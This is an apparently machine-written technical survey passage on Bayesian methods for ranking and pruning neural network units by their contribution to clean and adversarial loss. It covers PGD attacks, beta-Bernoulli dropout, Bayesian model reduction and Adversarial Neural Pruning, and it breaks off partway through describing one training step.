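# Bayesian approaches to ranking neural network features by their contribution to clean and adversarial loss

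## Units, masks and the two losses

Neural network pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute little to its predictions, usually to make the network smaller or faster. Deciding what to remove requires ranking the parts, and the ranking depends on which inputs matter. An image classifier can do well on ordinary photographs but fail on the same photographs after an attacker changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice. A part of the network that helps with the ordinary photographs may do harm on the altered ones. Bayesian approaches assign a probability to whether each part should stay. They start with a probability that favours removal and revise it using a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are.

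### What a unit computes

A network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A *unit*, or feature, is one neuron or one convolutional filter, together with the value it outputs. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, very often the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. A convolutional filter does the same calculation on a small patch of an image and repeats it at every position, so its output is a grid of values called a feature map.

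A *mask* is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a unit's output. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, attach such a switch to every filter. In slightly simplified symbols, filter $k$ with weights $w_k$ and constant $b_k$ turns the previous layer's output $h$ into

$$z_k = m_k \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w_k * h + b_k), \qquad m_k \in \{0,1\}.$$

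When $m_k = 0$, later layers receive only zeros from filter $k$, so an engineer can delete it. Masks can also act on single weights, but zeroing scattered weights often doesn't make a network run faster on ordinary hardware. This is one reason to use structured pruning, which removes whole units.

### Clean loss and adversarial loss

Write $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on an input $x$ with correct label $y$. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The *clean loss* is its average over unaltered inputs:

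$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

The *adversarial loss* lets an attacker add a change $\delta$ to each input first. No pixel may move by more than a fixed limit $\varepsilon$, and the attacker picks the worst change within it:

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

For a deep network that maximum has no closed formula, so researchers approximate it. The usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard for both attack and training. One step reads

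$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises, and $\Pi$ pulls the result back inside the limit if it has strayed out.

As an example, a toy classifier has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two units. Unit A outputs $x_1$ and unit B outputs $20x_2$. Neither unit has a nonlinearity, which keeps the arithmetic short. The score $s$ is the sum of the two outputs. The classifier predicts class +1 when $s$ is positive and class −1 when it is negative, and the loss on an input of class $y$ is $\ln(1+e^{-ys})$. Every input of class +1 is (1, 0.1), and every input of class −1 is (−1, −0.1). The example uses $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.15$.

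For class +1, the score starts at 3 and the loss at 0.049. The gradient is about (−0.047, −0.95), so lowering either input raises the loss. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so it lowers both inputs by 0.15, to (0.85, −0.05). The score is now −0.15, which gives the wrong class, and the loss is 0.77. A second step would reach (0.70, −0.20), but that is 0.3 from the start in both inputs, so the projection moves it back to the limit at (0.8, −0.1). The score there is −1.2 and the loss is 1.46. No permitted change gives a higher loss, and the mirror-image class gives the same result, so the toy example's adversarial loss is 1.46.

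On a real network, the loss PGD reaches is only a lower bound on the true maximum, and more steps and restarts tend to reach a higher one. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It correctly classified 93.2% of test digits attacked with one PGD run of 40 steps, but 89.3% when the attack used 100 steps and 20 restarts. A figure for *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under attack, therefore means little without the attack and the limit used. In *Adversarial Pruning*, a survey of pruning methods that aim to preserve robustness, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) regard any single attack as an unreliable test. They recommend AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that usually lowers accuracy more than one PGD run does.

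*Adversarial training* is the direct attempt to make the adversarial loss small:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

For each batch, the training loop runs PGD against the current weights, then takes an ordinary training step on the attacked inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 within a limit of 8, on pixel values from 0 to 255. The resulting network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack, while ordinary training gave 95.2% on clean images. They also found that small networks trained this way sometimes learned nothing and gave every input the same label. This matters for pruning because robust classification needs more capacity than ordinary classification, and pruning reduces capacity.

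### What a unit contributes

A unit's *contribution* to a loss is the rise in that loss when someone removes the unit:

$$\Delta_k = L(\text{network without unit } k) - L(\text{full network}).$$

There is one such number for the clean loss and another for the adversarial loss. A negative value means that removal helps. In the toy classifier the two disagree completely:

| | Contribution to clean loss | Contribution to adversarial loss |
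|---|---|---|
| Unit A (outputs $x_1$) | +0.08 | +0.66 |
| Unit B (outputs $20x_2$) | +0.26 | −1.09 |

Anyone pruning on clean loss would give up A first. On adversarial loss, B is worse than useless.

The adversarial column assumes that the attacker computes a new attack against the *pruned* network. Reusing the original attack can make pruning look more effective than it is. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) identifies the filters that a PGD attack exploits in Inception-v3, a large image classifier. Disabling the 16 worst cut the original attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 74% to 67%. However, the paper notes that the network remains vulnerable to a new attack designed with knowledge of which filters were disabled.

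Even with the right definition, contributions of single units do not add up to a good pruning decision. The actual problem, in the form that Piras and colleagues give it, is to find the best mask that keeps at most $k$ entries:

$$m^* \in \arg\min_{\|m\|_0 \le k}\; \sum_{i} L(\theta \odot m,\, x_i,\, y_i),$$

where $\|m\|_0$ counts the entries that are not zero and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With $K$ units there are $2^K$ possible masks. The classifier VGG-16 has 4,224 feature maps, as Molchanov and colleagues note, and $2^{4224}$ is a number with 1,272 digits. Removing one unit at a time needs only $K$ evaluations. It is also, as *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) makes explicit, a shortcut that assumes the parts to be independent.

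Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed units from a small digit classifier with 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing one of those 20 lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and removing another lowered it by 1.4. Removing some pairs lowered accuracy by more than the two single removals added together. Redundancy would explain this, because if two units do the same job, removing either one has little effect while the other remains.

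Molchanov and colleagues measured exactly how removing each feature map changed the loss of a VGG-16 that they had adapted to recognise bird species. They then used these measurements to fix the pruning order, and pruned without retraining. Pruning first the maps whose removal *lowered* the loss gave lower accuracy than pruning first the maps whose removal changed the loss least in either direction. They attribute this to instability that builds up from large changes, even when each change is beneficial on its own.

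One remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a unit's effect over many different subsets of the other units. Ghorbani and Zou estimated it for 17,216 filters, once for clean accuracy and once for an adversarial score, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.3. The correlation is low partly because their adversarial score subtracts clean accuracy from the attack's success rate. A high adversarial score marks a filter that the attack depends on, so the positive correlation means that filters useful for clean accuracy had some tendency to be the exploitable ones.

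### Useful features that do not survive an attack

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer a reason why this should happen. For them a feature is any function $f$ from inputs to numbers, and in a deep network they identify the features with the outputs of the last layer before the final classification. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label, and *robustly useful* if some correlation remains after the worst permitted change:

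$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful but non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. Unit B is an example, because its output times the label is 2 on clean inputs and −2 under attack. For unit A, which is robust, the values are 1 and 0.8. Minimising the clean loss does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, because the clean loss depends only on usefulness.

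To check that real data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 training images very slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned each to a different class, then relabelled the images with that class. The new labels look wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly when the new classes were random, and 43.7% when they followed a fixed rule that made the visible content point to the wrong answer. Guessing would give 10%, so the tiny changes carry real predictive information. They add that adversarial vulnerability may have other causes too.

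Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, dispute how much this shows. They trained networks on non-robust features in four ways and compared each with the same kind of training on normal images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, ordinary supervised training kept 64.5% of normal accuracy, while contrastive learning, which uses no labels, kept 7.4%. They conclude that such features are shortcuts tied to one style of training. This objection matters little for ranking the units of a supervised classifier, since a shortcut that lowers the clean loss still belongs in a clean ranking. Their other finding is a more serious problem. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on images containing only robust features yields a robust classifier, but Li and colleagues found little of that robustness left under AutoAttack, so sorting good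 features from bad may not be enough to make a network safe.

### Prior, posterior and the price of keeping a unit

A Bayesian method starts with a *prior* $p(m)$, a statement of how probable each mask is before any data come in. For pruning the prior is sparse, meaning that it puts most of its weight on masks with many zeros. Bayes' rule then combines it with the data $\mathcal{D}$ to give the *posterior*:

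$$p(m \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid m)\,p(m)}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

Here $p(\mathcal{D} \mid m)$ is the probability that the network with mask $m$ assigns to all the correct training labels. With cross-entropy, its logarithm is minus the clean loss summed over the $N$ training inputs. The denominator is hard to compute because it is a sum over all $2^K$ masks.

*Variational inference* gets around this by giving up on the exact posterior. It takes a simple distribution $q$, for instance one independent on/off probability per unit, and adjusts it until it lies as close to the posterior as its form allows. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, applied the idea to the weights of a network and set out the algebra. Minimising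 the distance to the posterior amounts to maximising the *evidence lower bound*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid m)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p\big),$$

which is data fit minus a penalty for moving away from the prior. They call the penalty the complexity cost.

For a single unit the trade can be written out in full. Suppose the prior gives each unit a 1-in-10 chance of staying, and hold the other masks fixed. The best value of $\pi$, the probability that the unit's mask is 1 (its keep probability), satisfies

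$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \log\frac{0.1}{0.9} + N\,\Delta_k.$$

The first term on the right is about −2.2, so a unit has to lower the summed training loss by that much to reach even odds. When the toy classifier has 20 training inputs and each unit is assessed with the other left in place, the clean loss gives a $\pi$ of 0.35 for A and 0.96 for B. With the adversarial loss, $\pi$ is above 0.99 for A and almost zero for B.

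If $q$ also leaves the other masks uncertain, $\Delta_k$ becomes an average over the masks that are likely under $q$. This addresses part of the interaction problem, but a $q$ with independent units still cannot represent "keep one of these two, it doesn't matter which". The penalty for keeping a unit also becomes very small per image as the dataset grows. Over 50,000 images, a penalty of 2.2 is about 0.00004 per image, and almost any unit reduces the loss by more than that. This is one reason to multiply the KL term by a factor β, which lets the penalty be set by hand.

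The alternative that takes the least computation is to rank units by magnitude and remove those with the smallest weights. This doesn't estimate how much removal would change either loss, or give any measure of uncertainty, and its record is mixed. Molchanov and colleagues compared magnitude rankings, layer by layer, with the measured effect of removal. The rank correlation was between 0.17 and 0.36 in four networks adapted to new tasks, and 0.57 in a network tested on its original task, where magnitude did about as well as any score they tried. *AC-SINDy* (2026), which concerns models that discover equations, links the weakness of magnitude to parameters that act jointly through shared intermediate steps, as the weights of a deep network also do.

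A posterior can distinguish two weights of equal magnitude if the data determine one more precisely than the other. Blundell and colleagues ranked weights by absolute posterior mean divided by posterior standard deviation. Removing the lowest-ranked 95% of weights from a digit classifier raised test error from 1.24% to 1.29%. *Bootstrap Your Own Variance* (2023) reports that, without retraining, pruning by this ratio outperformed pruning by magnitude. Neither experiment tested adversarial attacks. Variational methods also tend to understate uncertainty, so their standard deviations are more reliable for ranking weights than as absolute estimates.

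The loss inside the evidence lower bound can be clean, adversarial or a mixture of the two, and the optimisation runs the same way. With an adversarial or mixed loss, however, the result is a posterior only in a looser, generalised sense. Ordinary cross-entropy comes from label probabilities that sum to one, but taking the worst case separately for each label generally makes them sum to less than one.

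## Pruning on clean loss alone: beta-Bernoulli dropout

Most Bayesian pruning methods use the clean loss because they aim to make the network smaller and don't consider adversarial attacks. They all give each part of the network its own prior variance, noise level or keep probability, which training adjusts along with the weights.

### From relevance determination to dropout

The oldest version is *automatic relevance determination*, which David MacKay and Radford Neal introduced in the 1990s for the input layer of small networks. Each input has its own prior variance, a number that says how far from zero its weights are likely to lie, and training picks the variances that make the observed data most probable. A single weight is enough to see how this removes things. Suppose the data on their own put the weight at $\hat w$ with a standard error of $s$, and the prior is a normal distribution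 around zero with variance $v$. The estimate then has variance $v + s^2$, and the value of $v$ that makes it most probable is

$$v = \max(0,\; \hat w^2 - s^2).$$

If the estimate is smaller than its own standard error, the best prior variance is exactly zero and the weight disappears.

This works well for linear models but does not carry over easily to deep networks, as Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, point out. (This is Dmitry Molchanov. The 2016 study of filter pruning is by Pavlo Molchanov.) They got a similar effect from dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. A common variant multiplies by Gaussian noise instead, and they gave each weight its own noise level:

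$$w = \theta\,(1 + \sqrt{v}\,\epsilon), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

Here $v$ is the noise variance relative to the weight's size, which corresponds to a dropout rate of $v/(1+v)$. Their prior is log-uniform, so it favours no particular scale. Under this prior the KL term depends only on $v$ and falls as $v$ grows. The term is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, so an increase of one nat cancels a fall of one in the summed cross-entropy. By their approximation, the KL term is about 2.9 nats for a weight whose noise is a tenth of its size, 0.4 for one whose noise equals its size, and zero for one with unlimited noise.

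Noise in an important weight raises the loss, so $v$ stays small for that weight. Where the noise does no harm, $v$ keeps growing, and $\theta$ shrinks to zero at the same time because huge random values would spoil the predictions. The weight then drops out. Ranking weights by $1/\sqrt{v}$ means ranking them by the mean divided by the standard deviation, the ratio that Blundell and colleagues used.

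Earlier work had capped $v$ at 1 because larger values made the gradients too noisy for training. Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov lifted the cap by learning the absolute noise $v\theta^2$ as a separate parameter, which removes the noise from the gradient for $\theta$. They reported up to 280 times fewer parameters on LeNet, a small digit classifier, and up to 68 times fewer on a network similar to VGG, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

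In the same year, Neklyudov and colleagues put the noise on whole units instead of single weights, which makes the pruning structured. But because the noise is continuous, a unit is never exactly off. *Neural Feature Governance* (2026) objects that the zeros are therefore only approximate, and that there is no principled way to convert a dropout rate into the probability that a given neuron should be in the network. A mask that is either 0 or 1 is better suited to pruning.

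### The beta-Bernoulli model

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Network Sparsification with Dependent Variational Beta-Bernoulli Dropout*, use such a mask. Each unit $k$ in a layer of $K$ units has a keep probability $\pi_k$, and the model draws a new mask $m_{n,k}$ from it for every input $n$:

$$\pi_k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha/K,\, 1), \qquad m_{n,k} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(\pi_k).$$

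They set $\alpha/K$ to 0.0001 in every layer. The prior density is then $c\,\pi^{c-1}$, where $c = \alpha/K$. Its mean is about 0.0001, so under the prior a layer of 500 units has 0.05 active units on average. Most of the probability is much closer to zero than the mean, with 97.7% of it on values of $\pi$ below $10^{-100}$.

For the approximate posterior over $\pi_k$ they chose the Kumaraswamy distribution, which has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, for each unit:

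$$q(\pi; a, b) = a\,b\,\pi^{a-1}(1-\pi^a)^{b-1}.$$

The Kumaraswamy distribution looks much like a beta distribution but is easier to sample. To draw a sample, we pick $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute $\pi = (1-u^{1/b})^{1/a}$. This formula is smooth, so gradients can pass through it to $a$ and $b$.

The mask itself is a problem for gradient descent, because a value that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful slope. During training, a soft version replaces it:

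$$m = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\Big)\right),$$

where $u$ is another uniform random number and $\tau$ is a temperature, which they set to 0.1. With $\pi = 0.9$, a draw of $u = 0.5$ gives a mask of 1 to nine decimal places and a draw of $u = 0.05$ gives 0.0006. Only draws close to $u = 0.1$ give anything noticeably in between, so the mask is above one half 90% of the time, as it should be.

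The KL term has a closed form. For one unit it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{a-c}{a}\Big(-\gamma - \Psi(b) - \frac{1}{b}\Big) + \log\frac{ab}{c} - \frac{b-1}{b},$$

where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant and $\Psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The masks add nothing to it, because prior and posterior draw them in the same way once $\pi$ is known. A unit therefore has one cost, however many training images there are.

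The network's weights have no posterior in this model. Lee and colleagues start from a trained network and keep adjusting the weights as ordinary single values, with weight decay, while they learn $a$ and $b$. After training, each unit's output is multiplied by its mean keep probability,

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi] = \frac{b\,\Gamma(1+1/a)\,\Gamma(b)}{\Gamma(1+1/a+b)},$$

and units whose mean is below 0.001 go. They also tried thresholds of 0.01 and 0.0001 and found no significant difference.

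### What it costs to keep a unit

With $b = 1$ the formulas are short enough to work by hand. The posterior becomes $\mathrm{Beta}(a, 1)$, the same family as the prior, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi] = \frac{a}{a+1}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \log\frac{a}{c} + \frac{c}{a} - 1.$$

A unit with a mean keep probability of 0.9 has $a = 9$ and a KL penalty of $\log(90{,}000) - 1$, or about 10.4 nats. At the pruning threshold of 0.001, $a \approx 0.001$ and the penalty is about 1.4 nats. At β = 1, the unit therefore has to lower the training loss, summed over all the images, by about 9 nats to justify the higher keep probability, which is 0.00018 nats per image with 50,000 images. Fixing $b$ makes little difference here, since the penalty is 10.5 nats with $b = 2$ and the same mean of 0.9.

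Training can choose any value in between, and this is where a ranking comes from. Call the mean keep probability $p$, hold the other masks fixed, and let $N\Delta_k$ be the unit's contribution to the clean loss summed over the $N$ training images. A unit that is on for a fraction $p$ of the time saves $p\,N\Delta_k$, so training minimises

$$-\,p\,N\Delta_k + \beta\left[\log\frac{p}{(1-p)\,c} + \frac{c\,(1-p)}{p} - 1\right].$$

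At β = 1 this function can have two local minima, one at $p \approx c$, where the unit is practically removed and incurs no penalty, and one where $p(1-p) \approx 1/(N\Delta_k)$. The second is lower once the contribution exceeds about 11.6 nats. This threshold is above 9 because a unit at $p = 0.0001$ incurs even less penalty than one at 0.001, and because a unit that is on 90% of the time provides only 90% of its saving.

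| Contribution over the whole training set (nats) | Per image, with 50,000 images | Best mean keep probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 12 | 0.00024 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.0004 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.999 |

Above break-even, sorting units by keep probability gives the same order as sorting them by contribution. Units below break-even all end up with a keep probability of about 0.0001, so they effectively tie. No unit's best keep probability lies between 0.0001 and 0.9, which fits the finding that moving the threshold hardly mattered. Varying the factor β can separate the tied units. Raising β from 1 to 8 moves break-even to about 92 nats, and the order in which units drop out as β rises also ranks them. If β starts low enough, this ranking includes the units with small contributions.

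In practice the ranking is rougher than this, because gradient descent can settle at the wrong minimum. The upper minimum exists once a unit is worth 4 nats, so a unit that starts switched on may stay on even if it is worth less than 11.6 nats. A unit that has already fallen to 0.0001 will stay there unless it is worth about 2,500 nats.

The keep probabilities of different layers aren't always comparable. In one of their networks, Lee and colleagues multiplied the KL term by a further factor of 20 in the first convolutional layer and 8 in the second, because those layers have so few filters that the penalty on them was too weak. A single ranking across that network's layers would partly reflect these hand-set factors.

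Strictly speaking, $\pi$ is the rate at which a unit is used. The model draws a new mask for every image, so $\pi = 0.9$ means that the unit is on for nine images in ten, which isn't quite the same as being 90% sure that the unit belongs in the network. Part of the objection in *Neural Feature Governance* therefore applies to beta-Bernoulli dropout too. That paper proposes giving each neuron an explicit inclusion probability, finding the most probable layer size, and keeping that number of neurons, starting with the most probable.

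### What the method removed

The 2018 results were good for their time. On MNIST, Lee and colleagues pruned a fully connected network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 500 and 300 units, and a test error of 1.63%. The pruned network had 137 inputs, hidden layers of 90 and 37 units, and an error of 1.59%. Pruning less, to 288 inputs and hidden layers of 114 and 65 units, lowered the error to 1.26%. On CIFAR-10, pruning a network similar to VGG to less than a quarter of its arithmetic changed the error from 7.13% to 7.18%. With a third of the arithmetic, the error was 6.45%. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, had the largest drop in error, from 33.10% to 29.27%. These figures are medians of three runs.

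The improvement in error illustrates that removing units can regularise a network as well as shrink it. It is less clear whether the beta-Bernoulli prior is responsible for the improvement, because the other Bayesian methods in the comparison came close. One based on the information bottleneck left 138, 98 and 26 units in the fully connected network at 1.60% error. On the convolutional digit network, Neklyudov and colleagues' noise-based method left slightly fewer units in most layers than beta-Bernoulli dropout, but its error was 0.70%, compared with 0.66% for beta-Bernoulli dropout.

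The "dependent" in the paper's title refers to an extension in which the keep probability varies with the input. The extension multiplies $\pi_k$ by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how strongly the unit responds to the current image. With it, the fully connected network used on average 93 inputs and 35 and 25 hidden units per image, at the same 1.59% error. In the later layers, images tended to use the same filters as others of their class and different filters from images of other classes. This makes the network smaller at run time, but the units no longer have a single ranking, and an attacker who changes the image can now change the mask as well.

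### Later methods on the clean loss

Beta-Bernoulli dropout leaves the engineer to choose a prior, a β and a threshold. *Bayesian model reduction* takes the threshold out of the engineer's hands. The idea is to train the network once under a broad prior $p$, and then ask how probable the data would have been under a different prior $\tilde p$ that holds a given unit at zero. Nobody has to retrain anything to find out, because the likelihood is the same under both priors and cancels. The change in the log probability of the data is

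$$\Delta F \approx \log \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\!\left[\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)}\right],$$

where $q$ is the approximate posterior from training. If $\Delta F \ge 0$, the data are at least as probable without the unit, and it goes. When $\tilde p$ is a spike at zero, this comes down to whether the posterior density at zero is higher than the prior density there.

The Gaussian case makes the connection to signal-to-noise ratios plain. With a standard normal prior and a posterior with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the rule is to prune when

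$$\frac{|\mu|}{s} \le \sqrt{2\ln(1/s)}.$$

The cutoff is about 2.1 when $s = 0.1$ and 3.0 when $s = 0.01$. So the method compares the usual ratio with a threshold that rises as the posterior gets narrower.

*BMRS* (Wright, Igel and Selvan, 2024) applies this to whole units, using Neklyudov and colleagues' multiplicative noise. The main comparison is with a fixed signal-to-noise threshold of 1, which Neklyudov and colleagues recommended. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the fixed threshold removed 99.8% of a fully connected network's parameters and reduced its accuracy to 10%, which is chance level. Model reduction with a spike-like prior removed 93.2% of the parameters and left accuracy at 85.0%, compared with 88.2% for the unpruned network. The fixed threshold did better on CIFAR-10 with a pretrained ResNet-50, a much larger image classifier, where it removed 92% of the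 parameters against 87% for model reduction, with nearly the same accuracy. Model reduction also lost 11 points of accuracy on a small convolutional network with Fashion-MNIST.

Wright and colleagues' two choices of $\tilde p$ ranked units differently. The spike-like prior put them in nearly the same order as the signal-to-noise ratio. The alternative prior spreads over a range of small values, and a unit is pruned if the posterior puts more probability on that range than the original prior does. This prior often gave the better network, but its order had a very low or negative correlation with the signal-to-noise order, and accuracy fell faster when units were removed in the order it gave. They conclude that it is suitable for a single split into units to keep and units to remove, but not for ranking them. *Bayesian sparsification for deep neural networks with Bayesian model reduction* (2023)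 argues for the same technique on grounds of efficiency, since the rival horseshoe priors need many more parameters.

Dhahri, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Shaving Weights with Occam's Razor*, return to MacKay's original idea. They give every weight or unit its own prior precision (one over the variance) and tune what may be millions of these during training, to maximise the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the data averaged over all weights. That average is an impossible integral for a deep network, so they approximate the posterior by a Gaussian around the current weights $\theta_*$, which is called a Laplace approximation:

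$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) \approx \log p(\mathcal{D}, \theta_*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left|\tfrac{1}{2\pi}P\right|.$$

The posterior precision matrix $P$ is the sum of the loss's curvature and the prior precisions. Its diagonal gives a pruning score for each weight $j$, $P_{jj}\,\theta_j^2$, with no extra computation, and a unit's score is the sum over its weights. If one treats $P_{jj}$ as one over the posterior variance, a weight's score is its squared signal-to-noise ratio, which gives Blundell and colleagues' ranking with a different posterior. Half of the curvature part of the score is the standard quadratic estimate of how much the loss rises when the weight is set to zero.

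Their experiments separate the effect of the training from the effect of the score. With 95% of a ResNet's weights removed and no retraining, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as follows:

| | Ordinary training | Marginal-likelihood training |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude score | 32.9% | 81.8% |
| Posterior score | 37.5% | 90.0% |

Changing the training adds about 50 points, and changing the score adds 5 to 8, though at 80% sparsity magnitude did slightly better than the posterior score, 91.6% to 90.8%. Much of the benefit of the Bayesian treatment therefore comes from making the network easy to prune, after which even a crude ranking does fairly well. Dhahri and colleagues note that fine-tuning after pruning closes some of the gap for the other methods. They found the same pattern when they pruned whole units, again most clearly at high sparsity.

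In *SoU-RHS*, Mouallem Rosa and Arbel (2026) use a *horseshoe prior*, which pulls most filters strongly towards zero but lets a few stay large. Each filter's weights share a scale, which is the product of one number for the filter and one for its layer. The method removes a filter if the posterior probability that this scale is below 0.001 exceeds 0.9. They found that with the ordinary regularised horseshoe, the number of surviving filters changed a lot with the threshold, because weak filters ended up small but not close to zero. They fixed this by multiplying the KL term for the filter scales by $10^{-9}$ and leaving the other KL terms unchanged. *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (2026) had already applied this mechanism to small digit classifiers, where it removed redundant hidden units during training.

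The surviving architecture then depended much less on the threshold and on the width of the starting network, and it was substantially smaller than those that two non-Bayesian methods found. This result is odd from a Bayesian point of view. Beta-Bernoulli dropout gets its ranking from the KL term for each keep probability, whereas Mouallem Rosa and Arbel get a cleaner separation by nearly removing that term from the quantity they prune on. The remaining quantity is close to a point estimate of each filter's scale, although the model still treats the weights as uncertain.

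*Push Puppet Networks* (Kubinec, 2026) applies learned inclusion probabilities to a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Training draws the penalty for keeping units at random in two thirds of the steps and sets it to zero in the rest, so one trained model covers many sizes and the user can choose the penalty afterwards. This resembles ranking units by the β at which they drop out. However, a neuron's inclusion probability depends on the norm of its weights, with some learned rescaling, minus a threshold that the whole layer shares, so the order within a layer is close to a magnitude ranking. The method also has no posterior over inclusion in the sense that Lee and colleagues do. The evidence is early, as it comes from a single-author preprint that reports how well the model predicts text but not how well it performs on tasks.

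### Clean-loss pruning under attack

With 50 training inputs, clean-loss pruning raises the toy classifier's adversarial loss from 1.46 to 2.13. Unit B reduces the clean loss by about 13 nats and unit A by about 4. The break-even point is 11.6, so the method keeps the exploitable B and removes the robust A.

Real networks don't show that damage, but they don't show much benefit either. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, trained beta-Bernoulli dropout on clean images and attacked the result with 40 steps of PGD and random restarts. The limit on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was 0.03 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and on MNIST it was 0.3. Each figure is an average over five runs:

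| | Clean accuracy, unpruned | Clean accuracy, pruned | Robust accuracy, unpruned | Robust accuracy, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.29% | 99.34% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.76% | 92.91% | 13.79% | 14.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.44% | 69.40% | 2.81% | 3.12% |

Pruning removed 76% of the CIFAR-10 network's units, and its robust accuracy rose by half a percentage point. The standard deviations are 0.8 and 0.5, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The gain on CIFAR-100 is probably real, but it is only 0.3 points. For comparison, adversarial training of the full network gave a robust accuracy of 49.85% on CIFAR-10. The pruned CIFAR-10 network also did slightly better against attacks computed on a different network and then transferred, with 42.88% accuracy compared with 41.65% for the unpruned one.

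Distortion, the average change in a unit's output under attack, did fall, from 0.077 to 0.037 on CIFAR-10. But removed units count as zero in that average. If about three quarters of the units were removed, the rest must have an average distortion of roughly 0.15, twice the original figure. The estimate is rough because distortion is averaged layer by layer and the pruning may be uneven, but it would explain how distortion can halve while robust accuracy stays the same.

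*Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for a different method, which samples from the posterior instead of approximating it with a simple distribution and uses a prior that allows weights to be exactly zero. The paper finds that the resulting sparse networks can be more robust to input noise than dense ones. Noise is a much easier test than PGD, though, because the effects of random changes to thousands of pixels largely cancel out, while an attacker chooses every change to increase the loss.

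The table doesn't show whether pruning by the clean ranking removes robust units, because an ordinary network has so little robustness to lose. A better test is to prune on clean loss, freeze the mask, and then train the remaining weights adversarially. Madaan and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy was marginally higher than with adversarial training of the full network, and clean accuracy was lower. So a clean mask leaves enough units for adversarial training, at least at the sparsity they tested, but training the mask itself on attacked inputs gave clearly higher robust and clean accuracy.

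## Adversarial Neural Pruning: which loss trains the mask

Adversarial Neural Pruning uses the same kind of random mask as beta-Bernoulli dropout but trains it on attacked images. Madaan, Shin and Hwang posted the first version in August 2019 and revised it three times, the last in July 2020, when it appeared at ICML. In the October 2019 version, *Adversarial Neural Pruning* (2019), they say that their Bayesian framework ranks features by how much each contributes to the clean loss and to the adversarial loss. But in their formulas, the mask learns from the adversarial loss alone, and the clean loss can affect it only by changing the weights.

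### One training step

Training starts from a finished network. The commands that Madaan and colleagues published with their code first train a base network, apparently on clean images, since only the later commands switch on adversarial training. They then run 200 passes through the training set with the mask and the attack switched on. For each batch of images, the training loop does the following:

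1. It draws masks from the current keep probabilities, in the soft form that lets gradients through.
2. It runs PGD against the masked network.
3. It takes a gradient step on the weights $\theta$.
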